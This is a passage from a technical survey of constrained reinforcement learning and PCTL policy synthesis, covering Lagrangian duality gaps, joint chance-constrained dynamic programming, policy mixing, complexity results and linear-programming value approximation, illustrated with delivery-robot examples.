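If the robot may not choose at random, the lowest upper bound is still 6.67 but the best feasible reward is 6, leaving a gap of 0.67. Suppose a medium route becomes available, with a reward of 6.5 and a crash probability of 0.05. It is then the best feasible deterministic choice, but no penalty makes it the top choice. Even at a penalty of 22.2, its penalized reward is only 5.39, compared with 5.56 for each of the other routes.

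Ramirez and colleagues show the same problem in a continuous example, minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x\le\epsilon$. The solution is $x=\arcsin\epsilon$, but every fixed penalty gives an endpoint of the interval. The endpoint $x=\pi/2$ violates the constraint, while $x=0$ satisfies it with unnecessary slack and gives the worst possible value of the objective.

Deterministic policies can close the gap when the state supplies enough randomness. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses the fact that deterministic policies achieve a convex set of values in a non-atomic MDP, in which no single state has positive probability. For example, instead of randomizing its choice, a robot could take the short route whenever a randomly varying sensor reading falls in the lowest sixth of its range.

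#### Knowing the multiplier is not enough

Strong duality gives the best reward but doesn't always identify a policy that achieves it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent that monitors two regions. From a central location the agent must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the centre. Its objective is to spend as much time as possible at the centre, subject to spending at least a third of its time in each region.

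Choosing each available action with equal probability is optimal. The optimal multipliers are both 1, which makes every location equally rewarding, so every policy maximises the Lagrangian, including one that stays in a single region forever.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the multipliers while the agent acts. When the agent has spent too little time in a region, that region's multiplier rises until the agent goes there. They prove that the long-run averages satisfy the constraints with probability one, and that the average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size of the updates. This guarantee covers the whole sequence of actions, and no single policy used along the way has to be close to optimal.

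A delivery robot that used this method over many trips would take the short route on about one trip in six. Its average crash probability would be 0.05, but it would be 0.2 on each trip by the short route. If the limit applied to each trip separately, the robot could not follow this schedule and would have to choose its route at random each time.

### Dynamic programming when the whole run must stay safe

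Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, solve a problem with many steps. They minimise cost instead of maximising reward, and they require the system to stay in a safe set $\Omega$ throughout a run of $N$ steps with probability at least $p$. Leaving out a final cost that depends on the last state, the problem is

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr{}^{\pi}(s_0,\dots,s_N\in\Omega)\ge p .$$

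Control engineers call the requirement a joint chance constraint because it covers all time steps together.

Ordinary dynamic programming assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the next decision. The constraint breaks this Markov property because the best action can also depend on whether the run has already failed. Suppose the robot is in a safe state at step 10. If it has been safe so far, it should avoid a violation, but if it left the safe set at step 3, the run has already failed and further caution only reduces the reward.

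Li and Fu's absorbing states also remember a violation, but they stop the run, whereas here the system keeps moving and accumulating cost. Schmid and colleagues instead add a binary variable $b$ to the state:

$$b_0=\mathbf{1}(s_0\in\Omega),\qquad b_{t+1}=b_t\,\mathbf{1}(s_{t+1}\in\Omega).$$

The variable equals 1 as long as the run has been safe and stays at 0 after the first violation. Adding it at most doubles the number of states. It is a very small example of the automata that record progress through a task.

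For a fixed multiplier, the planner works backwards from the last step:

$$J_N(s,b)=-\lambda b,\qquad J_t(s,b)=\min_a\Big\{c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,J_{t+1}(s',b')\Big\},$$

where $b'=b\,\mathbf{1}(s'\in\Omega)$. A run that ends with $b=1$ earns a bonus of $\lambda$, and the rest of the calculation is ordinary dynamic programming.

For example, suppose the robot has one step left and $\lambda=20$. A shortcut has cost 2 and leaves the safe set with probability 0.3, while a detour has cost 5 and is always safe. If the run has been safe so far, the detour is better because its value, $5-20=-15$, is lower than the shortcut's, $2-0.7\cdot20=-12$. If the run has already failed, the robot can no longer earn the bonus, so the shortcut is better because it has the lower cost.

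#### One charge per run or one per step

Schmid and colleagues compare this recursion with an earlier method that adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every unsafe step. The earlier method needs no extra variable, but it can rank policies wrongly. In their example, one policy has a probability of 0.1 of becoming unsafe early and staying unsafe for three steps. Another has a probability of 0.2 of becoming unsafe at the last step. The expected penalties are $0.3\lambda$ and $0.2\lambda$, so if the two policies have equal costs, the earlier method chooses the riskier one however large $\lambda$ is.

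The new method did substantially better in tests. For a simulated vehicle that had to stay safe with probability 0.6, it had an expected cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for the earlier method. In a fishery model, the population had to stay above a critical level for 100 steps with probability 0.75. The new method gave a catch of 130.13 units, compared with 121.69 when the planner penalized every unsafe step.

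### Checking feasibility and finding the multiplier

Before searching for a multiplier, the planner should find out whether any policy can meet the requirement. It can do so by ignoring cost and maximising safety:

$$W_N(s)=\mathbf{1}(s\in\Omega),\qquad W_t(s)=\mathbf{1}(s\in\Omega)\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{t+1}(s').$$

The value $W_0(s_0)$ is the highest achievable probability of staying safe from the starting state. If it is below $p$, the problem is infeasible whatever the multiplier. The planner also computes the policy that maximizes reward without the constraint, and that policy's probability of staying safe. If this probability is at least $p$, the policy is also optimal for the constrained problem, and the constraint does not reduce the reward.

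If several policies tie for the lowest cost, the planner should choose the safest. The Lagrangian recursion with a small positive $\lambda$ approximates this choice. Its policy is at least as safe as any lowest-cost policy, and its cost exceeds the minimum by at most $\lambda$.

With several requirements, a separate check for each one is not sufficient, as the earlier example with a safe and a risky procedure showed.

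Maximising the probability of success is itself difficult for large systems. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (Schmid, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses dynamic programming to plan only the horizontal movement of a quadcopter model with 12 state variables, and leaves the rest to a tracking controller. In a labyrinth, the quadcopter reached its goal in 40% of runs. Such a result can show that a requirement is feasible but not that a stricter one is infeasible, because a policy outside this two-layer design might do better.

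#### Bisection

If the problem is feasible but the minimum-cost policy is not safe enough, the planner searches for the multiplier $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ rises, the resulting policy's safety and cost never decrease, so the planner can use bisection. It keeps a lower value that gives too little safety and an upper value that gives enough, tests their midpoint, and replaces one of them with it.

The search can start from $\lambda=0$ at the lower end. At the upper end, Schmid and colleagues use

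$$\frac{\text{cost of the safest policy}-\text{lowest possible cost}}{\text{highest possible safety}-p}.$$

For the delivery robot, this is $(10-0)/(1-0.95)=200$, with lost reward in place of cost. Bisection tries a series of values, much like tuning a penalty by trial and error, but it tests each value against the constraint, and the planner finishes by combining two policies instead of choosing one.

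#### Mixing two policies

Let $v_{\text{low}}$ and $v_{\text{high}}$ be the safety probabilities of the policies at the two ends. The planner uses the safer policy with probability

$$q=\frac{p-v_{\text{low}}}{v_{\text{high}}-v_{\text{low}}}$$

and the cheaper one otherwise, which gives a safety of exactly $p$. The agent draws one of the two policies before the run begins and follows it to the end. Two deterministic policies are always sufficient, because each policy corresponds to a point in a plane with cost on one axis and safety on the other. The mixtures of all these points form their convex hull, and any point of a hull in the plane that matters here lies between two policies' results. If the frontier is strictly curved at the required level, one deterministic policy is enough.

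For the delivery robot, the policies at $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=200$ are the short and long routes, with safety 0.8 and 0.98. The formula gives the long route a probability of 5/6, which is already the optimal policy. The planner doesn't know this yet, so it relies on a bound that Schmid and colleagues give for the excess cost:

$$q(1-q)\,(\lambda_{\text{high}}-\lambda_{\text{low}})\,(v_{\text{high}}-v_{\text{low}}).$$

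The bound starts at 5. Each bisection step halves the interval between the multipliers, so after ten steps the bound is about 0.005.

### Solving the problem by linear programming

Bisection approaches the optimal multiplier but may never reach it. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024) solve finite models exactly with two linear programs in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*. The first treats $\lambda$ and the values $J_t$ as unknowns and maximises the value of the starting state. For every available action, each value must be at most the action's cost plus the expected next value.

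The first program maximises only the value of the starting state, so it may return values that are too low for other states, and a policy based on them could choose bad actions. The second program therefore fixes the multiplier and maximises the values of all states. The planner then finds the highest-reward and the safest policies among those that use only optimal actions for this multiplier, and mixes them as before.

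Schmid and colleagues also extend the method to tasks with a target. The extra variable then has three values, which mark a run as failed, in progress or successful. They tested three tasks on a simulated vehicle, with its speed as the cost and a horizon of 15 steps. The planner used an 11 by 11 grid of positions and 12 actions, and the calculations took between 391 and 579 seconds.

| Task | Required probability | Safest policy on the grid | Optimal mixture on the grid | Same mixture in the continuous model |
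|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the safe set | 90% | cost 11.87, success 94.70% | cost 3.63, success 90.00% | cost 3.95, success 86.35% |
| Reach a target | 60% | cost 24.87, success 88.24% | cost 12.55, success 60.00% | cost 12.11, success 55.81% |
| Reach a target and avoid unsafe states | 25% | cost 12.20, success 26.82% | cost 9.51, success 25.00% | cost 9.39, success 23.40% |

The last few percentage points of safety can add a lot to the cost. In the first task, accepting 90% safety instead of 94.7% reduced the cost by 69%. In the second task, the optimal mixture combined a policy that succeeds 64.04% of the time at a cost of 13.57 with one that succeeds 51.72% of the time at a cost of 10.45. Between these two policies, each additional percentage point of success raises the cost by about 0.25.

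The solutions are exact only for the grid. In the continuous model, all three mixtures fell short of their required probability by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Optimal policies that give up

Once a run has failed, the optimal policy only minimises the remaining cost. In the tests by Schmid and colleagues, a vehicle that had entered the forbidden area kept driving through it instead of leaving as fast as possible. In high-risk situations in the fishery model, the controller tried to catch whatever fish remained.

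An optimal policy may also skip the task in some runs. Suppose a robot must complete a delivery with probability at least 0.6. An attempt always succeeds and uses 20 units of energy, while staying at the depot uses none. The policy that uses the least energy on average attempts the delivery in only 60% of runs, because the constraint permits failure in the other 40%. This reduces average energy use from 20 units to 12.

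This behaviour is a correct solution to the stated problem, so a better solver would not remove it. The same incentive can arise in Li and Fu's problem whenever a failed run earns more reward than a successful one.

### Counting the cost of successful runs only

In June 2026, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, proposed a different objective that ignores the cost of unsafe runs. Simply setting that cost to zero would create a new incentive: the agent could turn an expensive run into a failure to make its cost disappear. They avoid this by letting the planner give each run $\rho$ a weight $w(\rho)$ between 0 and 1, which applies to both the cost and the constraint:

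$$\min_{\pi,w}\ \mathbb{E}^\pi\big[w(\rho)\,C(\rho)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}^\pi\big[w(\rho)\,\mathbf{1}(\rho\text{ is safe})\big]\ge p,$$

where $C(\rho)$ is the total cost of the run. An unsafe run cannot help satisfy the constraint, so the planner gives it a weight of 0. Very expensive safe runs also receive a weight of 0, so the agent gains nothing by making them fail. The remaining safe runs must still have a total probability of at least $p$.

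For a fixed multiplier, the Lagrangian of this problem gives a weight of 1 to safe runs with cost below $\lambda$ and 0 to all other runs. Schmid and colleagues give the threshold as $\lambda(1-p)$, which would be correct only if the weight also multiplied the constant $p$ in the constraint. The constrained MDP they then solve implies a threshold of $\lambda$.

The weight depends only on a run's total cost and whether the run was safe. The planner therefore records the accumulated cost in the state, as it did with the energy budget, and chooses the weight in an extra step at the end. Dynamic programming and bisection then work as before. In the experiments, a grid of 50 by 50 positions and 225 cost levels gave 562,500 states.

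#### A one-step example

Schmid and colleagues illustrate the change with a choice between two actions. One has a cost of 0 and always fails, and the other has a cost of 1 and succeeds with probability 0.5. The required probability of success is 0.25.

Under the standard objective, the only optimal policy takes each action half the time, which gives an average cost of 0.5 and a success probability of exactly 0.25. Under the new objective, always taking the costly action is also optimal, with a weight of 0.5 on each successful run and a success probability of 0.5.

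The new objective removes the advantage of giving up, but it leaves a tie in this example because taking each action half the time is still optimal. Schmid and colleagues suggest a second optimisation to find the safest of the tied policies. As printed, it maximises the weighted probability of success, which is 0.25 for both policies, so it would not break this tie, although maximising the unweighted probability would. They found no measurable ambiguity of this kind in problems with more than a trivial number of steps.

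#### The delivery-robot test

In a simulated delivery task, the robot had to reach a target safely with probability 0.6 while using little energy. Under the standard objective, it sometimes gave up on the delivery and otherwise took a long but safe route. Under the new objective, it took shorter routes closer to the obstacles and failed only when a manoeuvre near them went wrong. Across 1,000 simulations, successful runs had an average cost of 21.8 under the standard objective and 19.7 under the new one, a reduction of about 10%.

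Schmid and colleagues then compared the objectives in four other environments, again with a required probability of 0.6. They solved the new problem by dynamic programming and by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy through simulated trial and error. The table gives the average cost of successful runs, then that of failed runs.

| Environment | Standard objective, dynamic programming | New objective, dynamic programming | New objective, reinforcement learning |
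|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 / 0.96 | 16.23 / 6.85 | 15.30 / 7.77 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 / 0.68 | 14.31 / 6.75 | 16.30 / 11.67 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 / 0.72 | 12.63 / 6.83 | 14.45 / 8.26 |
| Balls | 9.21 / 0.73 | 7.04 / 4.10 | 9.31 / 5.28 |

Under the standard objective, failed runs had an average cost below 1 because the robot mostly stayed near its starting point. Their average cost was much higher under the new objective because the robot was trying to reach the target. With dynamic programming, the new objective reduced the cost of successful runs in all four environments, by 1% to 24%.

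Reinforcement learning produced lower-cost successful runs than dynamic programming only in the simple environment. It could do so because the dynamic program also used an approximate model, with a grid of positions and 50 sampled actions. In the environment with a slit, reinforcement learning learned a longer route instead of the shortcut through the slit. Part of the difficulty is that the robot receives the bonus for success only at the end of a run, so it has little guidance early in training.

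Reinforcement learning took between 91 and 132 minutes per environment, while dynamic programming took 80 to 110 seconds for each value of the multiplier. This advantage depends on the small state space. Schmid and colleagues also prove a bound on the safety lost when a policy computed on a grid runs in the continuous model. On a regular grid, the bound shrinks in proportion to the cell size. A planner can compensate by raising the required probability by the value of the bound, if a policy can still meet the higher requirement.

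#### Choosing between the objectives

The standard objective suits problems where violations are reversible and a run's costs matter even if it fails. Schmid and colleagues give the example of a building that reaches 26 °C in summer instead of the intended 23 °C, which makes the occupants less comfortable for a while but still saves energy. Their 2023 paper adds that the standard problem fits tasks that repeat many times from the same state and in which the constraint no longer matters after a violation.

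The new objective suits irreversible failures, such as a plane crash, where fuel savings are irrelevant. It is a poor choice if the cost of failed runs still matters to the operator. In the simple environment, the average cost over all runs was 12.53 under the new objective and 9.84 under the standard one, because the robot spent energy on attempts that failed.

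## Which formulas can be handled and what kind of policy they need

The exact methods in the previous section handle one requirement on a whole run. The problem is harder when a formula contains several requirements, deadlines or nested probability operators, and its difficulty also depends on which policies the planner may use. For some formulas, a linear program finds a feasible policy or proves that none exists, but for others no algorithm can decide whether a feasible policy exists.

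### Several bounds at once

Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, use linear programming to decide whether a single policy can meet several probability bounds. The simplest case has absorbing targets $T_1,\dots,T_n$ and a run that starts outside them. The unknown $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For every state $s$ outside the targets, the program requires

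$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\mu(s)+\sum_{s',a}x(s',a)\,P(s\mid s',a),\qquad x(s,a)\ge 0,$$

so the agent leaves each state as often as it enters or starts there. For each target, it adds

$$\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,P(T_i\mid s,a)\ge p_i .$$

The left side is the probability of reaching $T_i$, computed as in Li and Fu's translation. A requirement to avoid $T_i$ puts an upper bound on the same sum. The solution gives a memoryless policy that chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_b x(s,b)$. Some policies loop forever, which makes the expected number of visits infinite, so Etessami and colleagues preprocess the model to rule this out.

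In one example, an agent chooses among three actions. The first reaches target 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches target 2, the second reaches only target 2, with probability 0.8, and the third reaches each target with probability 0.5. No single action reaches target 1 with probability at least 0.54 and target 2 with probability at least 0.3, but choosing the first action 40% of the time and the third 60% of the time gives exactly these probabilities.

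Solving the program takes time polynomial in the size of the model. Computing the whole trade-off frontier between two targets can take longer, because the number of corners on it grows faster than any polynomial in some models constructed by Etessami and colleagues. They show that an approximate frontier can still be computed in polynomial time.

The number of requirements also matters if reaching a target does not end the run. The agent must then remember which targets it has visited, and with ten targets there are 1,024 possible sets to distinguish. In *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014) give an algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the size of the list of requirements. They also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial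 amount of memory. If each target set lies inside the next, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

Budgets are hard to handle even on their own. Randour and colleagues note that deciding whether a policy can reach a target within a cost limit with a given probability is PSPACE-hard. The known algorithm's running time grows with the numerical size of the limit, as does the number of copies of each state in the energy-budget example. With several kinds of cost that can be negative as well as positive, as when a robot recharges on the way, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

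### When a policy needs memory

A deadline can make memory necessary even if the formula has no nested operators. Suppose a robot that enters a loading bay must visit a scanner with probability at least 0.9. It must also leave through the gate within three steps of entering, again with probability at least 0.9:

$$P_{\ge 0.9}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{scanner}]\;\wedge\;P_{\ge 0.9}[\mathsf{F}^{\le 3}\,\text{gate}].$$

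From the bay, the robot can move to the scanner or the gate. The scanner always sends it back to the bay, and the run ends at the gate. A robot that remembers whether it has been scanned can meet both requirements with certainty by going to the scanner, returning to the bay and then moving to the gate.

Under a memoryless policy, the robot must choose with the same probabilities each time it is in the bay. If it chooses the scanner with probability $q$, it visits the scanner with probability $q$ and leaves in time with probability $1-q^2$. These two probabilities are equal at $q\approx 0.618$, so no memoryless policy can satisfy each requirement with probability above 0.618. Without the deadline, $q=0.9$ would be sufficient, but the robot would visit the scanner nine times on average before leaving.

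Li and Fu say in their conclusion that memoryless policies are sufficient for approximate optimality in their class of formulas, and they leave finite-memory policies to future work. They do not prove that memoryless policies are sufficient, and their class includes deadlines. The constraint in their grid-world test gives the robot 14 steps to reach region B, counted from the step after it visits region A. A memoryless policy cannot depend on how many of those steps remain.

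The statement can also fail for a single formula with no deadline. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 for every step it works, breaks down with probability 0.01 at each such step, and can shut down for good at any time. The constraint is $P_{\le 0.05}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{breakdown}]$ and the discount factor is 0.9. A policy that works for five steps and then shuts down has a breakdown probability of 0.049 and a value of 4.02. The best memoryless policy continues working with probability 0.84 at each step and has a value of 3.34, which is 17% lower.

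Counting steps helps because only the reward is discounted, so doing the permitted amount of work early earns more reward. Etessami and colleagues prove that randomized memoryless policies suffice for several undiscounted reachability bounds, and they cite a similar result for several discounted rewards. Neither result covers Li and Fu's problem, which combines a discounted reward with an undiscounted constraint. Their algorithm searches only memoryless policies, and the best of these may earn less reward than a policy that counts steps.

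### Full PCTL

Full PCTL also allows probability operators inside other probability operators. How hard it is to decide whether a feasible policy exists then depends on which policies are allowed.

| Policies allowed | Difficulty for full PCTL |
|---|---|
| Memoryless and deterministic | NP-complete |
| Memoryless, possibly random | NP-hard, and solvable with polynomial memory |
| Finite memory | Undecidable |
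| Any dependence on the history | Undecidable, and harder than the halting problem |

"NP-complete" means that a proposed policy is easy to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one. A memoryless deterministic policy is a list with one action per state, and a standard model-checking algorithm can quickly test the Markov chain it produces. But there are too many such lists to test them all, since 100 states with four actions each give about $10^{60}$.

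Randomized policies can also need irrational probabilities. In 2006, Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues gave an example in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* where a formula requires the product of each pair of three action probabilities to equal 1/2. Each probability must then be $\sqrt{1/2}\approx 0.707$, so a planner cannot write the only feasible memoryless policy as a list of fractions.

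In the undecidability proof, a policy with unlimited memory encodes a whole number in a probability by repeating a choice that number of times. A formula can then force two encoded numbers to match by requiring an event to have a probability of exactly 5/8. Brázdil and colleagues use this to construct an MDP whose feasible policies correspond to computations of a simple machine with two counters. A feasible policy exists exactly when the machine can return to its first instruction infinitely often, which no algorithm can decide.

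#### The status of plain PCTL

Ohlmann and colleagues describe this result inconsistently. The introduction of their 2025 paper calls PCTL synthesis undecidable for history-dependent policies, but a later section attributes the undecidability to logics slightly more expressive than PCTL, and a table lists plain PCTL as "Unknown". The version they published in 2026 keeps both wordings.

The 2006 theorem proves that PCTL synthesis is undecidable, as the introduction says. The formulas in its proof use only "eventually" and "always" with probability bounds, without step-bounded operators or sums of probabilities. Plain PCTL can express the condition "exactly 5/8" by combining "at least 5/8" with "at most 5/8". *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (2022) also treats the undecidability as known.

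#### Fragments between the extremes

Restricting the probability bounds can make the problem decidable. Brázdil and colleagues consider formulas whose only temporal requirements are that something happens eventually with probability 1, happens eventually with positive probability, or always holds with probability 1. For deterministic policies, the problem then takes exponential time in the worst case, and finite memory is enough.

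Adding "always, with positive probability" can make infinite memory necessary. One such formula requires that, with positive probability, the run never stops but always has some chance of stopping later. The risk of stopping must therefore keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. A policy with finite memory has only finitely many levels of risk, so a run that always has some chance of stopping will eventually stop with probability 1. Brázdil and colleagues describe a feasible policy that keeps an unbounded count of past random moves, and its runs continue forever with probability 2/3.

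*Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* studies a different restriction, in which a bounded-horizon condition must hold at every point of the run. An example is "from here, the probability of reaching the target within two steps is at least 9/16". The synthesis problem is decidable for deterministic policies but undecidable if policies may randomize.

### Continuing PCTL

Ohlmann and colleagues look for a fragment that keeps nested operators and general probability bounds but still has a usable algorithm. They call it Continuing PCTL and define its state formulas $\Phi$ and path formulas $\varphi$ by

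$$\Phi ::= a \mid \neg a \mid \Phi\wedge\Phi \mid P_{\ge q}[\varphi],\qquad \varphi ::= \Phi_1\,\mathsf{W}\,(\Phi_1\wedge\Phi_2),$$

where $a$ is a label. The operator $\mathsf{W}$, or "weak until", works like "until" except that a run also satisfies it if the first condition holds forever. The grammar repeats $\Phi_1$ on the right, so $\Phi_1$ must still hold at the moment when $\Phi_2$ becomes true. If $\Phi_2$ is always false, the formula means "always $\Phi_1$".

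The fragment has no "or", no "next" and no ordinary "until", so it cannot express "eventually". It can require a robot to stay out of danger until it reaches the goal, but it cannot require the robot to reach the goal.

Nesting can change which policy is best. Consider the formula

$$P_{\ge 7/12}\big[\mathsf{G}\,P_{\ge 7/12}[\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{crash}]\big].$$

The formula requires that, with probability at least 7/12, the run always stays in states from which the probability of never crashing is also at least 7/12. In an example by Ohlmann and colleagues, one route leads to permanent safety with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a state from which the robot crashes with probability 1/2. Another leads to permanent safety with probability 2/3 and otherwise to an immediate crash.

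The overall crash probability is 1/4 on the first route and 1/3 on the second, yet only the second satisfies the formula. On the first route, half of the runs enter a state where the chance of never crashing is 1/2, which is below 7/12. The second route avoids such states with probability 2/3.

#### From a global requirement to local inequalities

Ohlmann and colleagues add two lists to each state $s$: $\mu$ marks which parts of the formula the policy must make true from this point on, and $\nu$ gives a lower bound on the probability of each path formula. An action in this augmented MDP consists of an ordinary action and a new pair of lists for each possible next state.

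The policy must keep these entries consistent. It may mark $P_{\ge p}[\varphi_j]$ as true only if the bound $\nu_j$ is at least $p$, and it may mark a label as true only if the label holds in the current state. For a formula $\varphi_j=\Phi_1\,\mathsf{W}\,(\Phi_1\wedge\Phi_2)$, the bound must be 0 if $\Phi_1$ is not marked as true, and it can be as high as 1 if both $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ are. If only $\Phi_1$ is, the bound must satisfy

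$$\nu_j\le\sum_a\delta(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\nu_j^{s'},$$

where $\delta(a)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ and $\nu_j^{s'}$ is the bound assigned to the next state. The current bound therefore cannot exceed the average of the next ones.

Suppose a robot must have a probability of at least 0.95 of never crashing, and its next action has a 0.02 probability of causing a crash. The bound after a crash is 0, so the bound after survival must be at least $0.95/0.98\approx 0.969$. If the action leads to two safe states with equal probability, the policy could assign them bounds of 1 and 0.9, which average 0.95. These bounds serve as the policy's memory, because the robot can act differently in the same place depending on how much risk it is still allowed.

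If every reachable augmented state satisfies these conditions, the original policy satisfies the whole formula. Ohlmann and colleagues prove this for a larger safety fragment that also allows "or", "next" and an unrestricted weak until. The proof requires that the fragment exclude the ordinary "until". A robot that waits forever can keep a bound of 1 at every step without breaking the inequality, which is correct for "never crash" but would be wrong for "eventually reach the goal".

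#### Value iteration on lower bounds

The augmented MDP has infinitely many states because the bounds are real numbers. For each original state, the algorithm therefore stores a set of achievable combinations of bounds and marks. It discards a combination if another is at least as good in every entry.

The algorithm first finds states where the policy can satisfy a formula with certainty by staying forever among states with suitable labels, and gives them a bound of 1. If all bounds started at 0, averaging them would only give 0 again. In each round, the algorithm combines action probabilities with one stored combination from each next state, and stores the results that satisfy the local conditions. It stops when the starting state has a combination that meets all the required probabilities.

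The method is sound, meaning that after any number of rounds, each stored combination can be achieved by a policy that uses the current combination as its memory. The bounds are therefore safe to use before the computation converges, unlike a probability estimate that might be too high.

The completeness theorem requires strict feasibility, meaning that some policy still satisfies the formula after every probability threshold, including the nested ones, is raised slightly. Under this condition, the algorithm finds a feasible policy in a finite number of rounds. A threshold of 1 cannot be raised, so the theorem does not cover formulas that contain one, although the starting step may still find a policy for some of these formulas.

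The algorithm may also never stop if a policy can only just meet the threshold. Suppose that at each step a system enters permanent safety with probability 0.05, crashes with probability 0.05 and otherwise stays where it is. The true probability of never crashing is 0.5, but the lower bound after $n$ rounds is $0.5(1-0.9^n)$, so the algorithm confirms a threshold of 0.49 after 38 rounds but never confirms 0.5.

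If the formula is infeasible, the loop as printed runs forever, so the algorithm can confirm that a policy exists but not that none does. The theorem does not bound the number of rounds.

#### Experiments

Ohlmann and colleagues tested a robot on slippery floors with dangerous edges. The formula required the robot to remain in states from which it could avoid danger until it reached the goal with probability at least 0.6, and the algorithm maximized the probability of doing so.

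The first floor was a 7 by 7 grid with a central wall and more slippery ground on the left. Under the best policy, the robot entered the right-hand corridor and steered to stay in the fifth column. This route had a higher average risk of reaching danger than the left corridor, but a lower risk of entering a state where the 0.6 requirement failed. On a 9 by 10 grid with a hole in the wall, the best policy took the robot along the right side of the wall, or along the left side if it slipped too far left and the wall blocked its way.

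The algorithm also produced frontiers showing which combinations of probabilities were achievable. Both were step-shaped, and the second was not convex. With nested operators, a state either meets the inner threshold or fails it, so the average of two feasible combinations may not be feasible. Mixing policies is therefore not guaranteed to work as it did for a single bound.

The method finds a feasible policy but does not optimize reward. The model includes a reward function, and the introduction mentions optimizing reward, but the update rule never uses it. The algorithm stops at the first combination that meets the thresholds, regardless of how little reward its policy earns.

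### Improving reward by local search

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* does optimize reward. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, and the paper expresses the content of an obligation as a PCTL formula. For example, a home-care robot may be rewarded for finishing its tasks quickly and obligated to serve breakfast after the shower.

The algorithm searches among memoryless deterministic policies. For a formula $P_{\ge\lambda}[\Phi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\Phi_2]$, it starts with a feasible policy and visits the states one at a time. In each state, it calculates the probability of satisfying the until formula after each action, assuming the agent then follows its current policy. Among the actions for which this probability is at least $\lambda$, it switches to the one with the highest value if that improves the reward. Nested formulas require labelling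 states with the subformulas they satisfy, as is usual in model checking.

According to the paper's theorem, this search ends at a feasible local optimum, where changing the action in any one state cannot raise the reward without violating the constraint. Changing the actions in two states at once may still give a better policy. Excluding random choices can also reduce the reward, as it did for the delivery robot.

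The proof has a gap because the algorithm applies the threshold at the state whose action it is changing, whereas the constraint applies to the starting state. Suppose the robot reaches state $s$ with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails, and the policy succeeds from $s$ with probability 0.9. The overall success probability is 0.54, which meets a threshold of 0.5. The algorithm may switch to an action in $s$ that succeeds with probability 0.5, because this meets the threshold locally. The overall probability then falls to 0.3, so the policy is no longer feasible.

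The local test can also be too strict. If no action in a state succeeds with probability 0.5, the test leaves the algorithm no permitted action there, even if the robot visits the state so rarely that the overall constraint holds easily. Recalculating the probability at the starting state before accepting each change would fix both problems, but would require solving a system of linear equations for every proposed change.

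The paper tests the algorithm on models with four and six states, which are small enough to find the global optimum by trying every policy. In the four-state model, the search found the global optimum for both formulas tested. The optimal value was 71.05 under the first formula and 69.98 under the second, so the second constraint lowers the optimal value by at least 1.07, or 1.5%. In the six-state model, the search stopped at a worse local optimum for both formulas.

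Sometimes choosing a permitted action at random helps the search leave such local optima. With enough iterations, the search visits a global optimum, but by the paper's own account this is little more than brute force. For the until formula in the six-state model, choosing a random action 40% of the time worked best, reaching the global optimum in 42 of 100 runs.

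## Approximating the value function from above under a constraint

To handle large models, Li and Fu start with a linear program that solves an unconstrained MDP. They replace the table of values with features and the maximum over actions with a smooth function, then add the translated PCTL formula. Earlier work explains how much error the features and the smoothing can cause. Adding the formula creates a different problem, because the program can meet the constraint in a way that gives up far more reward than necessary.

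### Dynamic programming as a linear program

Let $TV$ be the Bellman update of $V$, which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with $V$ in place of $V^*$.

The linear program treats the value of each state as an unknown:

$$\min_V \sum_s c(s)V(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\le V(s)\ \text{ for all } s,a.$$

The positive numbers $c(s)$ are called state-relevance weights. Together, the inequalities require that $V\ge TV$ in every state.

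Any $V$ that meets this requirement is an upper bound on the optimal value $V^*$. Raising the values that go into a Bellman update never lowers the result, so applying $T$ to both sides of $V\ge TV$ gives $TV\ge T^2V$. Repeating the step gives

$$V\ge TV\ge T^2V\ge\dots\ge V^*,$$

because repeated updates converge to $V^*$. For example, if a state has a single action that earns 1 and stays there, and $\gamma=0.9$, the inequality is $1+0.9V\le V$. It holds exactly when $V\ge 10$, and 10 is the true value.

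Since $V^*$ itself satisfies the inequalities, it is the lowest feasible choice in every state, and the program returns it for any positive weights. Most of the literature on this method minimises costs, so the inequalities are reversed and feasible values are lower bounds. The results below are restated for rewards.

### Restricting the values to a few features

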